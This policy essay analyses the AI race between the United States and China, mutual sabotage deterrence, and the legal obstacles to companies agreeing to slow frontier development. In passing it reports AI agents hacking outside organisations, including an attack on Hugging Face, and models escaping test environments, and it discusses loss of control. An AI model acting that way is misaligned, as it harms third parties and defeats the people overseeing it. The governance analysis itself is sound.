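Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the distance between rivals matters, not who reaches some threshold first. A state whose AI is at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. They also cite research suggesting that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of the most important weapons. If robotics keeps improving slowly, a state with brilliant designs may still wait years for the factories. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States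 can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal lead in models would outweigh manufacturing, energy, minerals and allies.

China also has nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome them by tracking submarines, sabotaging launchers with tiny drones and shooting down missiles. He cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which missile defences stopped about 99% of 300 missiles. The same success rate against 500 nuclear warheads would let five through, probably enough to deter any president. Aschenbrenner would answer that superintelligence could do much better than 99%. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence planned them, though neither he nor Aschenbrenner can test his view.

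### Keeping the lead

A rival can catch up by stealing the leader's model or training on its outputs. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported that experts generally put AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five is enough to keep out the best-resourced states. Aschenbrenner agrees that security is poor and wants companies to secure their research before China steals it.

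Better security creates a different problem, according to Katzke and Futerman in *The Manhattan Trap*. If China can steal American research, it keeps pace. If it can't, it may attack the project before the Americans finish. They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

- China doesn't understand what superintelligence would mean, in which case there is little reason to race against it.
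- The project stays secret, which is unlikely when it needs enormous data centres.
- China thinks it might win, which means the race is close and nobody has time to spare for safety.

This argument assumes that governments are rational and well informed, which Rendall and colleagues doubt. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Any plan to win without a war therefore depends on another guess, about how leaders would react.

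### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of attack could prevent the race. They reason that a state that builds superintelligence will either control it and be able to dominate its rivals, or lose control of it and put everyone at risk. Rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, and a state that expects sabotage has little reason to start. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

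The sabotage would escalate in steps. Spies would first find out what the rival is building. Insiders or hackers could then secretly spoil its training runs, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear programme. If that failed, the saboteurs could openly attack power and cooling systems, then bomb data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. A state could bury its data centres, but they might take three to five times as long to build, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in.

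Hendrycks and his co-authors believe this standoff is already the default. To keep it stable, they want states to agree on what each step means, build large data centres far from cities and accept inspections to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from ordinary AI services.

MAIM would remove much of the reward for a gratuitous race between states, because no state would expect to finish it. It would also leave ordinary commercial competition unaffected, provided inspectors could distinguish it from such a race. MAIM rests mainly on the empirical guess that sabotage would work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even in wartime, cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target. AI may also help defenders find and fix their weaknesses. If hacking fails, the only remaining option is a missile strike, and a government might hit the wrong data centre because it misread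 what was happening inside.

Secrecy also makes the threat harder to believe. During the Cold War, each side could show that it had missiles without making them useless, but a state that reveals how it would hack a rival's data centre gives the rival a chance to fix the flaw.

Sabotage also does little to stop researchers from finding better algorithms or engineers from designing better chips. As these improve, a state will eventually be able to train dangerous systems without a giant data centre that its rivals can find. Hendrycks and his co-authors don't expect the standoff to last for decades either. MAIM is therefore more convincing as a way to gain time than as a permanent barrier. Even gaining time this way carries a risk of nuclear war, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether that risk is higher or lower than in an open race.

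### Controlling what the winner builds

The faster AI improves, the more a short lead is worth and the harder it is to control the technology. This is a central argument of Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap*. To give a state a decisive advantage, a system would have to outclass every other military and every other AI, so it would probably have to come from a very rapid jump in ability. Safety methods that worked on the previous system might then fail, with little time to develop new ones. Losing control of such a system would also be more dangerous than losing control of a weaker one, because it could defeat any army.

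Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. Hendrycks and colleagues think doing this at full speed would probably lead to loss of control. Nobody has built such systems, so this is a judgement, and other experts think control would be much easier.

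Supporters of speed reasonably reply that safety researchers may need stronger models, both to study and to use as assistants. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that this weakens the case for going slowly. But if development runs twice as fast, each generation of models is available for only half as long before a stronger one replaces it, so researchers learn less from it. The reply therefore supports reaching a useful model soon and then staying there for a while, which a state in a close race can't easily do.

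Technical control would not remove every danger either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also list deliberate misuse, preventive war, a series of shocks that overwhelms society, and a gradual handover of power to AI systems that each do exactly what their owners ask. Legislators and diplomats have to deal with many of these problems, and they can't work ten times as fast just because AI systems do.

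### Would the rival use it worse?

Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know what the Chinese government intends, but he argues that nobody should rely on its restraint, given its detention of a million Uyghurs, its suppression of Hong Kong, and the rest of its record. Without claiming to know which values are right, he prefers democracies because they let people experiment and correct mistakes. He fears that a dictator with superintelligence could permanently end that freedom.

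Katzke and Futerman share the preference for democracy but doubt that a race would protect it. A system that could overpower China could also overpower American courts and voters, and a few people in a company or a security agency would control it. Because a race demands secrecy and speed, the public would have little say in who they were. An American victory would still be better than a Chinese one, but by a smaller margin, so the United States would gain less by winning.

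A state also has to decide how bad a rival's victory would be compared with losing control of AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials who think this way might accept a double-digit percentage chance of catastrophe. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

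### When does racing pay?

An example with invented numbers shows how these judgements combine. The United States can race or hold back. It loses 100 if humans lose control of a superintelligent system, whoever built it, and 50 if China wins the race. It loses nothing if it wins or if both countries hold back.

A state that races alone has a 10% chance of losing control. If both race, the chance rises to 20% because neither dares to stop for safety. If they avoid that disaster, the United States has an 80% chance of winning. China has a 40% chance of racing if the United States holds back and a 50% chance if the United States races.

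If the United States races and China doesn't, the expected loss is 10. If both race, it is 20 from loss of control plus 8 from a possible Chinese victory, or 28 in all. These two cases are equally likely, so the expected loss from racing is 19. If the United States holds back and China races alone, the expected loss is 10 from loss of control plus 45 from a Chinese victory, or 55 in all. The chance that China races alone is 40%, so the expected loss from holding back is 22, and the United States does slightly better to race.

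| Assumptions | Expected loss from racing | Expected loss from holding back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 19 | 22 | Race |
| Chance of losing control doubles, to 20% alone and 40% if both race | 33 | 24 | Hold back |
| A Chinese victory costs 25 | 17 | 13 | Hold back |
| American racing makes China 90% likely to race | 26.2 | 22 | Hold back |
| Chance of losing control doubles and a Chinese victory costs 100 | 36 | 40 | Race |

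With the other numbers unchanged, the United States should hold back if its chance of losing control when racing alone exceeds 12.5%, if the loss from a Chinese victory is less than about 39, or if American racing makes China more than 67% likely to race. All three thresholds are close to the starting values, so people with fairly similar views could reach opposite conclusions. In the last row, a state that considers a rival's victory as bad as losing control still races, even though the chance of disaster is 40% if both states race.

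The example leaves out war, which could easily change the result. A 5% chance that racing starts a war with a loss of 80 would add 4 to the expected loss from racing, making it 23. Mutual restraint has a downside too. If it delayed medicines and economic growth, at a loss of 10, the expected loss from holding back would be 28.

China's reaction also matters a great deal in *Against racing to AGI*. In the version of its payoff table that accounts for both the dangers and the doubts about a decisive lead, each state gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But in this table, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races.

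Their case for restraint therefore depends on a state's ability to influence whether its rival races. With these payoffs, holding back is better only if racing would make the rival more than one and a half times as likely to race, for example by raising the chance from 40% to over 60%. The authors warn against reading much into the exact numbers, and they take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that states can make racing less likely through deterrence and cooperation.

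### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to race partly so that it can slow down later. He argues that a country with a large lead can give up part of it to work on safety, for example by delaying for six months at a critical moment or moving computing power from capability research to safety research. The United States could then offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules.

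Dario Amodei takes a middle position. In a January 2026 essay, he wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor. By September he wanted developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he calls building too fast reckless but says that not building could leave AI to authoritarian powers. On this view, democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over autocracies allows. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leaders can shape the rules, and that democracies already have a substantial advantage in computing power.

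Many precautions would barely reduce the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would set the United States back perhaps 1% or 2% in the race, compared with a tenfold advantage in computing power. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that Sacks's warning is a weak argument against modest rules such as required tests. It is a stronger argument against a long pause by the United States alone, though most people who propose a pause want China to join.

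A government with a lead won't necessarily use it well. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China not to attack while it is losing the race, and then to accept American terms. The plan also requires Washington to care about safety once it is winning, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. The plan depends heavily on politics, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of his forecasts, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions.

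### If the lead is only months

If Sacks is right that the lead is six to nine months, a six-month delay would use up most or all of it. Even in Gan's model, where every developer slows down together, a 12-month delay lowers the risk only from 75% to 47%. Aschenbrenner himself says that with a two-month lead the United States would almost certainly race without restraint, and that even a narrow win would probably be pyrrhic.

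A short lead therefore weakens the case for racing. If a few months are decisive, the winner has almost no time to make its system safe, and if they aren't, the United States can lose a few months without serious harm. Racing to protect such a lead makes sense only if months are decisive and control turns out to be easy, but the rapid AI progress that would make months decisive also makes control harder.

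The length of a lead in months is an imperfect measure of how much the leader can slow down, though. A country can use up a lead in time only once, but an advantage in computing power lets it work more slowly for as long as the advantage lasts. Parrack estimates that this advantage could let American companies work at just over half speed and still keep pace with Chinese ones. A rival that relies on copying may also close the gap quickly and then struggle to overtake, because it has nobody left to copy.

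The lead over China belongs to the country as a whole, but each company decides for itself whether to slow down. A developer that is nine months ahead of China and two weeks ahead of its nearest American competitor can delay its work by only two weeks before it loses first place at home. The United States can use the rest of its lead only if its companies slow down together.

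## Voluntary agreements to slow down, and antitrust law

American AI companies could agree to slow down together without waiting for a new law. On September 12, 2026, leaders of four of them publicly backed a slower pace. By December, two of the four had let in outside evaluators, but the companies had announced no shared limit on speed. One obstacle is that competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law.

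### Earlier plans for ending a race

OpenAI made such a promise in its 2018 Charter, before it had a product to sell. It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

This assist clause would remove the leader's reason to hurry when hurrying is most dangerous, because a company with nobody chasing it could spend months on testing. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival's values were good enough, and companies that have competed for years rarely think well of each other. The clause would also help little when several companies are almost level, because each can believe the others should assist it.

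Askell, Brundage and Hadfield took a more general approach in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that a developer is more likely to cooperate on safety if:

- it trusts its rivals to cooperate too;
- it gains more when everyone cooperates;
- it loses less if it turns out to be the only one cooperating;
- it gains less by taking advantage of rivals who cooperate;
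- it loses more if nobody cooperates.

In the earlier example of two developers, cutting a lone fast developer's share of the prize from 80% to 55% changes two of these. The careful developer then expects 36 instead of 16, and the fast one 44 instead of 64. This turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and trust becomes useful only after that change. Askell and her co-authors recommended correcting false beliefs about rivals, working together on safety research, opening AI development to more oversight and rewarding high standards.

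Asking developers to stop has achieved little. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all developers to pause training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that none could be confident the others would follow.

### From an employees' statement to a White House accord

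By June 2026, Anthropic had written in an essay on recursive self-improvement that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did the same and could prove it.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might outrun people's ability to control the results, and that competitive pressure kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

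The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helped establish common knowledge of the problem, meaning that people know others see it too. Common knowledge is valuable in a stag hunt, but employees can't bind their employers by signing a statement.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thought development should slow down, because AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought that even an extra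 year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
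3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The other leaders answered within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. Only Altman went further, saying OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Berkowitz adds that it was not yet clear whether the companies agreed on what "slow" meant.

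On September 29, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord. The company signatories were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists its four layers of protection:

- internal safety controls;
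- monitoring of those controls by the company itself;
- an independent outside audit;
- oversight by the company's board.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested a committee of about ten people would oversee it. The companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised to, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the steps into law later.

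The accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI. A company could satisfy all four layers at any pace, provided its controls kept up. The omission was deliberate, since Trump had promised earlier the same day never to stifle the technology's growth. Basu sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei signed but told reporters that the mechanism for dealing with the risks was "still under discussion".

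### What the companies had done by December

Embedded evaluators are the part of Amodei's plan that has progressed furthest. In October, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that six staff members of METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, now had employee-like access. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank they supervise. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

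OpenAI followed in mid-November. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

Some redaction is reasonable, because a report that described an unfixed security hole would help attackers. But redactions and delays matter more if rivals rely on these reports as proof that a company is keeping to an agreed pace. How much computing power a company devotes to research and how far its unreleased models have advanced are facts it would call confidential. Rivals would also learn little about what the company is doing now from a report that arrives three months late.

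These evaluators also lack the government backing that Karpf considers essential, so their main power is to publish or to resign in protest. That may embarrass a company into fixing a fault, but it is much less likely to make a company give up its lead.

OpenAI has also slowed some of its own work, as when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Altman described this as pacing, "which includes sometimes not training a model". OpenAI made each of these decisions on its own. Gan's model suggests that one developer slowing down alone reduces risk only about a quarter as much as a rule binding all three would, so the companies would have to slow down together to get the rest of the reduction.

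### Why the law distrusts agreements between rivals

Suppose four AI companies each spend $10 billion a year on a stronger model, and none wins customers from the others because all of them do it. If they agree to skip a year, they save $40 billion in total, and their subscribers keep paying the same price for last year's model. A company that skipped a year alone would lose customers. The agreement protects all four from that loss, which is why it is suspect under competition law.

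A genuine safety pact would look much like a collusive one from outside, because the companies would delay the same products and save the same money. A court couldn't distinguish them by asking whether the companies profit, since in Gan's model companies also gain from a genuine joint slowdown.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason. The plaintiff first shows that the agreement harms competition, and the defendants then show how it helps competition, such as by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can respond that a milder restriction would have achieved the same benefit. If this doesn't settle the case, the court weighs the harm against the benefit.

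Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, meaning a court condemns them without hearing any justification. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, warns that a court could see a coordinated pause as a limit on output, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

Even under the rule of reason, safety is a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition serves the public, and the engineers couldn't justify their ban by arguing that their field was an exception.

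AI companies have a better argument than the engineers had, since a disaster could kill people who never bought anything from them. But courts usually count only the benefits that an agreement brings to the market it restricts. Most of the people whom a slower pace would protect are outside that market, so the main reason for slowing down, preventing harm to outsiders, counts for little in the companies' defence. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a pause that starts only when a model fails a safety test and that outsiders monitor. Few company lawyers would want to test this, because a defendant that loses a private suit pays three times the damages.

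Past cases give some reason for the suspicion. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the country's largest carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls. The carmakers had presented their arrangement, which included shared patents and joint research, as cooperation on a public problem. The government alleged that they had also agreed not to compete in developing and installing the equipment. They settled without admitting wrongdoing. An agreement to slow AI development would have a different purpose, but companies could misuse it similarly, for instance to delay expensive safety features that none wanted to pay for first.

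### What companies may do together

The legal risk depends heavily on how the companies design their cooperation. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. They all resume once the danger has been investigated and dealt with. The scheme has four versions, which rely respectively on public pressure, a collective agreement, contracts with a shared auditor, and a law. Felstead compares their legal risks, and the table extends the comparison to other kinds of cooperation.

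| What the companies do | Antitrust risk in the United States | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides for itself to slow down | Low | There is no agreement |
| Share safety findings, or test each other's models | Low, if they leave out prices and release plans | Customers get safer products and the companies still compete |
| Write common safety tests through an open standards body | Low to moderate | Standards are lawful, but companies can use them to shut out rivals |
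| Sign separate contracts with one auditor who can pause them all | Moderate to high | One company's failed test holds back another's products |
| Agree on a pause or a speed limit | High | A court may see a limit on output |
| Ask Congress together for a speed limit | Very low | Competitors may lobby together |
| Obey a speed limit set by law | Very low | Companies are following the law, not a private deal |

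The companies have already done some of what is in the second row. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Felstead's earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, adds pooling resources to the list of useful cooperation. A 1984 federal law guarantees that courts will judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss if the partners register the venture. But the law doesn't protect agreements that stop the partners from doing other research, so it would help a joint safety laboratory but not a pause.

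Standards carry more risk because companies can rig them. In the early 1980s, American makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of the national electrical code. They recruited about 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic conduit at its annual meeting. Officially, they argued that plastic gave off toxic fumes in a fire. They won the vote narrowly but lost in the Supreme Court in 1988. Large AI developers could similarly push for a safety test that only a company with thousands of staff could run.

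A shared auditor would not fully solve the legal problem. Courts have long recognised "hub-and-spoke" conspiracies, in which rivals coordinate through a third party instead of directly. METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is a natural candidate for the auditor. The legal risk would be small if METR only reported on safety, but a plaintiff could call it the hub if each company promised to slow down whenever METR told it that the other had.

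### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on September 18, six days after Amodei's essay. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they accuse the companies of agreeing to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, which makes a subscription worth less. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and are asking for triple damages and an order to stop the coordination.

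The plaintiffs rely only on public statements and press reports. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' posts as the acceptance. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's request proves the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without a waiver proves intent.

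If courts accepted this reasoning, companies would be safer not asking whether their cooperation was legal, which is a bad incentive. Still, the plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*).

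Plaintiffs may find it hardest to prove that there was an agreement at all. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2007, they have had to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour by rivals alone isn't enough. "I agree with Dario" could be the acceptance of a deal or just an opinion. None of the posts quoted in the press names a rate of progress or a starting date. Lehane's remark is more awkward for the companies because it concerns private contacts, though talks about testing would be much easier to defend than talks about pace.

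Public remarks have helped a similar case go forward before. In 2016 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit by passengers who accused four airlines of agreeing to limit the number of seats. The evidence included executives' public praise of "capacity discipline", and two of the airlines later settled. The AI subscribers would also have to show what the alleged agreement has cost them, which may be difficult because OpenAI released another new model in November. No ruling in their case was publicly known by early December.

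### The argument over an exemption

Supporters of an antitrust exemption argue that fear of lawsuits stops useful cooperation, including cooperation that courts would allow. In *Pick Your Poison*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Zvi Mowshowitz said an antitrust waiver was the easiest first step the government could take, since it would let developers talk and test each other's models. Altman's view that OpenAI can start without a waiver doesn't necessarily contradict this, because a company can exchange test results under existing law and still need protection before it discusses the pace of development with competitors.

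The Trump administration responded to the companies' requests by accusing them of "moat-digging", or trying to protect themselves from competitors. David Sacks, who no longer works for the administration, said that if OpenAI and Anthropic didn't slow down voluntarily, it would show they wanted "regulatory capture". This is a fair criticism of a company that could pause alone and chooses not to, but a company in a stag hunt can sincerely want a joint slowdown and still refuse to go first.

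Critics on the other side of politics also distrust the request. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse and propose structured safety talks instead. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes antitrust experts from across the political spectrum, most of whom oppose a formal exemption. One points to the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another would rather have the government regulate AI directly, because the developers have shown that their incentives don't lead them to avoid the risks. The Chamber is a business lobby and quotes only a handful of anonymous experts, so this is only a sample of informed opinion.

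Most of these experts would still welcome official guidance. Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge the plan. The department and the Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces antitrust law, are also considering new guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Felstead wants the guidelines to specify when a court should judge a pause by the rule of reason.

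In guidance, the federal government can promise not to sue, but *Buist* shows that subscribers and state attorneys general can still sue. Only Congress can give full protection, and it has done so before for narrow purposes. In 2015 it let companies share information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability, while keeping the ban on using such exchanges to fix prices or divide up markets.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 also lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies that serve national defence, and the companies can then cite that approval as a defence in antitrust cases. The government used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. Using it to slow an industry down would stretch the law's purpose, and a president who promised never to stifle AI is unlikely to try. The White House Accord does not give companies this protection.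 In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had propped up petrol prices with the informal encouragement of government officials, because that encouragement did not exempt them from antitrust law.

An American waiver wouldn't apply in Europe, and Constantin writes that companies have nobody to ask for one there. Since 2004, companies in the European Union have had to decide for themselves whether an agreement meets the conditions for an exception, though the European Commission sometimes gives informal guidance. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to hold back technology by not competing to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

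The case for protecting safety talks from antitrust law is much stronger than the case for letting companies set a common pace. If developers tell each other how a model escaped from its test environment, the public benefits quickly and loses almost nothing. Companies that agree on a pace decide how much risk everyone else must bear and how long patients must wait for new medicines. They could go too slowly, to save money, or too fast, because most of the harm from a disaster would fall on others. Any exemption for agreements on pace would need published terms, a fixed end date and approval of the pace by a government body, so it would differ little from regulation.

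### Could rivals detect cheating?

A company that secretly breaks an agreement on pace gains on all the others. If the agreed pace is half of full speed, a company that goes at full speed gains the equivalent of half a month of full-speed work every month. If its rivals have a 20% chance of finding out each month, it cheats for five months on average and gains two and a half months of work. If the chance is 50%, it cheats for two months on average and gains one month of work. A gain of two and a half months could decide a race between companies that are weeks apart, and the others can't undo that gain by speeding up after they find out.

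Rivals can test a public model within hours of its release, but any cheating on an agreement to slow down has already happened by then. Automated AI research takes place on a company's own computers and can go on for months without producing anything outsiders see. Purchases of chips and electricity are easier to observe but, like satellite photographs of data centres, they don't show what the chips are used for.

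Employees are probably the best existing source of information. A secret project at a large developer would involve many people, and more than a thousand employees have endorsed the idea of pacing by name. Some would surely object, and researchers move between these companies often enough for news to spread. But employees who speak up may be punished, as the researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn say they were. Employees will also know less as AI agents take over the research, because a small team could then run a large project.

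Embedded evaluators could fill much of that gap if they could see how a company divides its computing power and were free to tell its rivals promptly. But telling rivals is legally risky, because competitors who exchange detailed, current information about their plans invite an antitrust suit. An evaluator could reduce the risk by reporting only whether a company was within the limit. A more basic problem, according to Felstead, is that the commitments, notices, checks and penalties that would make a pause work are also the evidence a plaintiff would use to prove that the companies had an agreement.

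Companies could ease both problems by agreeing to finish a set of safety tests before each big training run. An evaluator could check whether the tests were finished more easily than whether capabilities were growing 30% too fast, since nobody has a reliable unit for measuring capabilities. Amodei's description of pacing is similar, because he wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. A testing rule also looks more like a safety standard than a limit on output, so it would probably do better in court. But a company that could pass the tests quickly would barely slow down.

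Even perfect detection of violations constrains only companies that have joined the agreement. A developer that stays out can race ahead without breaking a promise, and each signatory then has to consider how long it can keep its promise without falling too far behind.

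## Laws and payments that change the incentives

A law binds even developers that would refuse to sign an agreement. Governments can limit speed directly or change what a developer gains by hurrying. Each tool acts on a different part of the race:

| Tool | What it changes for a developer |
|---|---|
| Legal safety minimum | Removes the gain from dropping precautions below the minimum |
| Liability and insurance | Makes it pay for harm that now falls on others |
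| Subsidy for safety work | Lowers the price of being careful |
| Shared windfall | Shrinks the prize for coming first |
| Speed limit | Removes the option of going fast |

### What the law requires now

The three main AI laws in California, New York and the European Union deal with safety plans, testing and disclosure. As of late 2026, no law in force in these places limits how fast a company may develop AI.

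| Law | In force | Maximum fine | Power over speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | None |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission can have a model withdrawn from the market |

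California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers must publish a report with each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks turns some voluntary promises into legal duties, but it also gives them a reason to promise less.

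New York's RAISE Act is similar, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. Illinois has a law of the same type, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI.

The European duties go further by normally requiring developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to assess and reduce the most serious risks, not just describe them. But the Act mainly covers models on the European market, and much of the race takes place before release. The EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that hacked outside organisations, and legal experts dispute whether the Act applies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google,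 Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

A fine deters only if its amount, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. In the 80% case of the worked example, a penalty of 21.5 was enough to make caution worthwhile. If regulators catch only one violation in four, the penalty has to be 86. California's maximum fine of $1 million is about what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

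A company can also meet these laws' publication requirements by publishing something bland. Moses (2026) complains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that developers' own risk reports underestimate threats, and notes that California law sets no standard a model must meet before release. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required safety testing, annual audits and the ability to shut models down. California has since created a voluntary system of state-approved auditors.

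A minimum standard based on results is harder to meet with paperwork alone. A regulator could give an outside team a month to get a model to help with a biological weapon, and block the model if the team succeeds. Developers would learn to pass any test they could see in advance, so the testers would have to keep changing the test.

### Making developers pay for the harm

Liability lets people who suffer harm recover the cost from whoever caused it. A developer that expects to pay has a reason to be careful even where no regulator has written a rule. American courts can already apply ordinary negligence and product liability law to AI companies. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI on both grounds, among others, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*. In the complaint, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs blames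 harm to users on the company's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race".

Under negligence law, a company can be liable for failing to take reasonable care even if all its rivals cut the same corners. In 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios, although most tugs had none.

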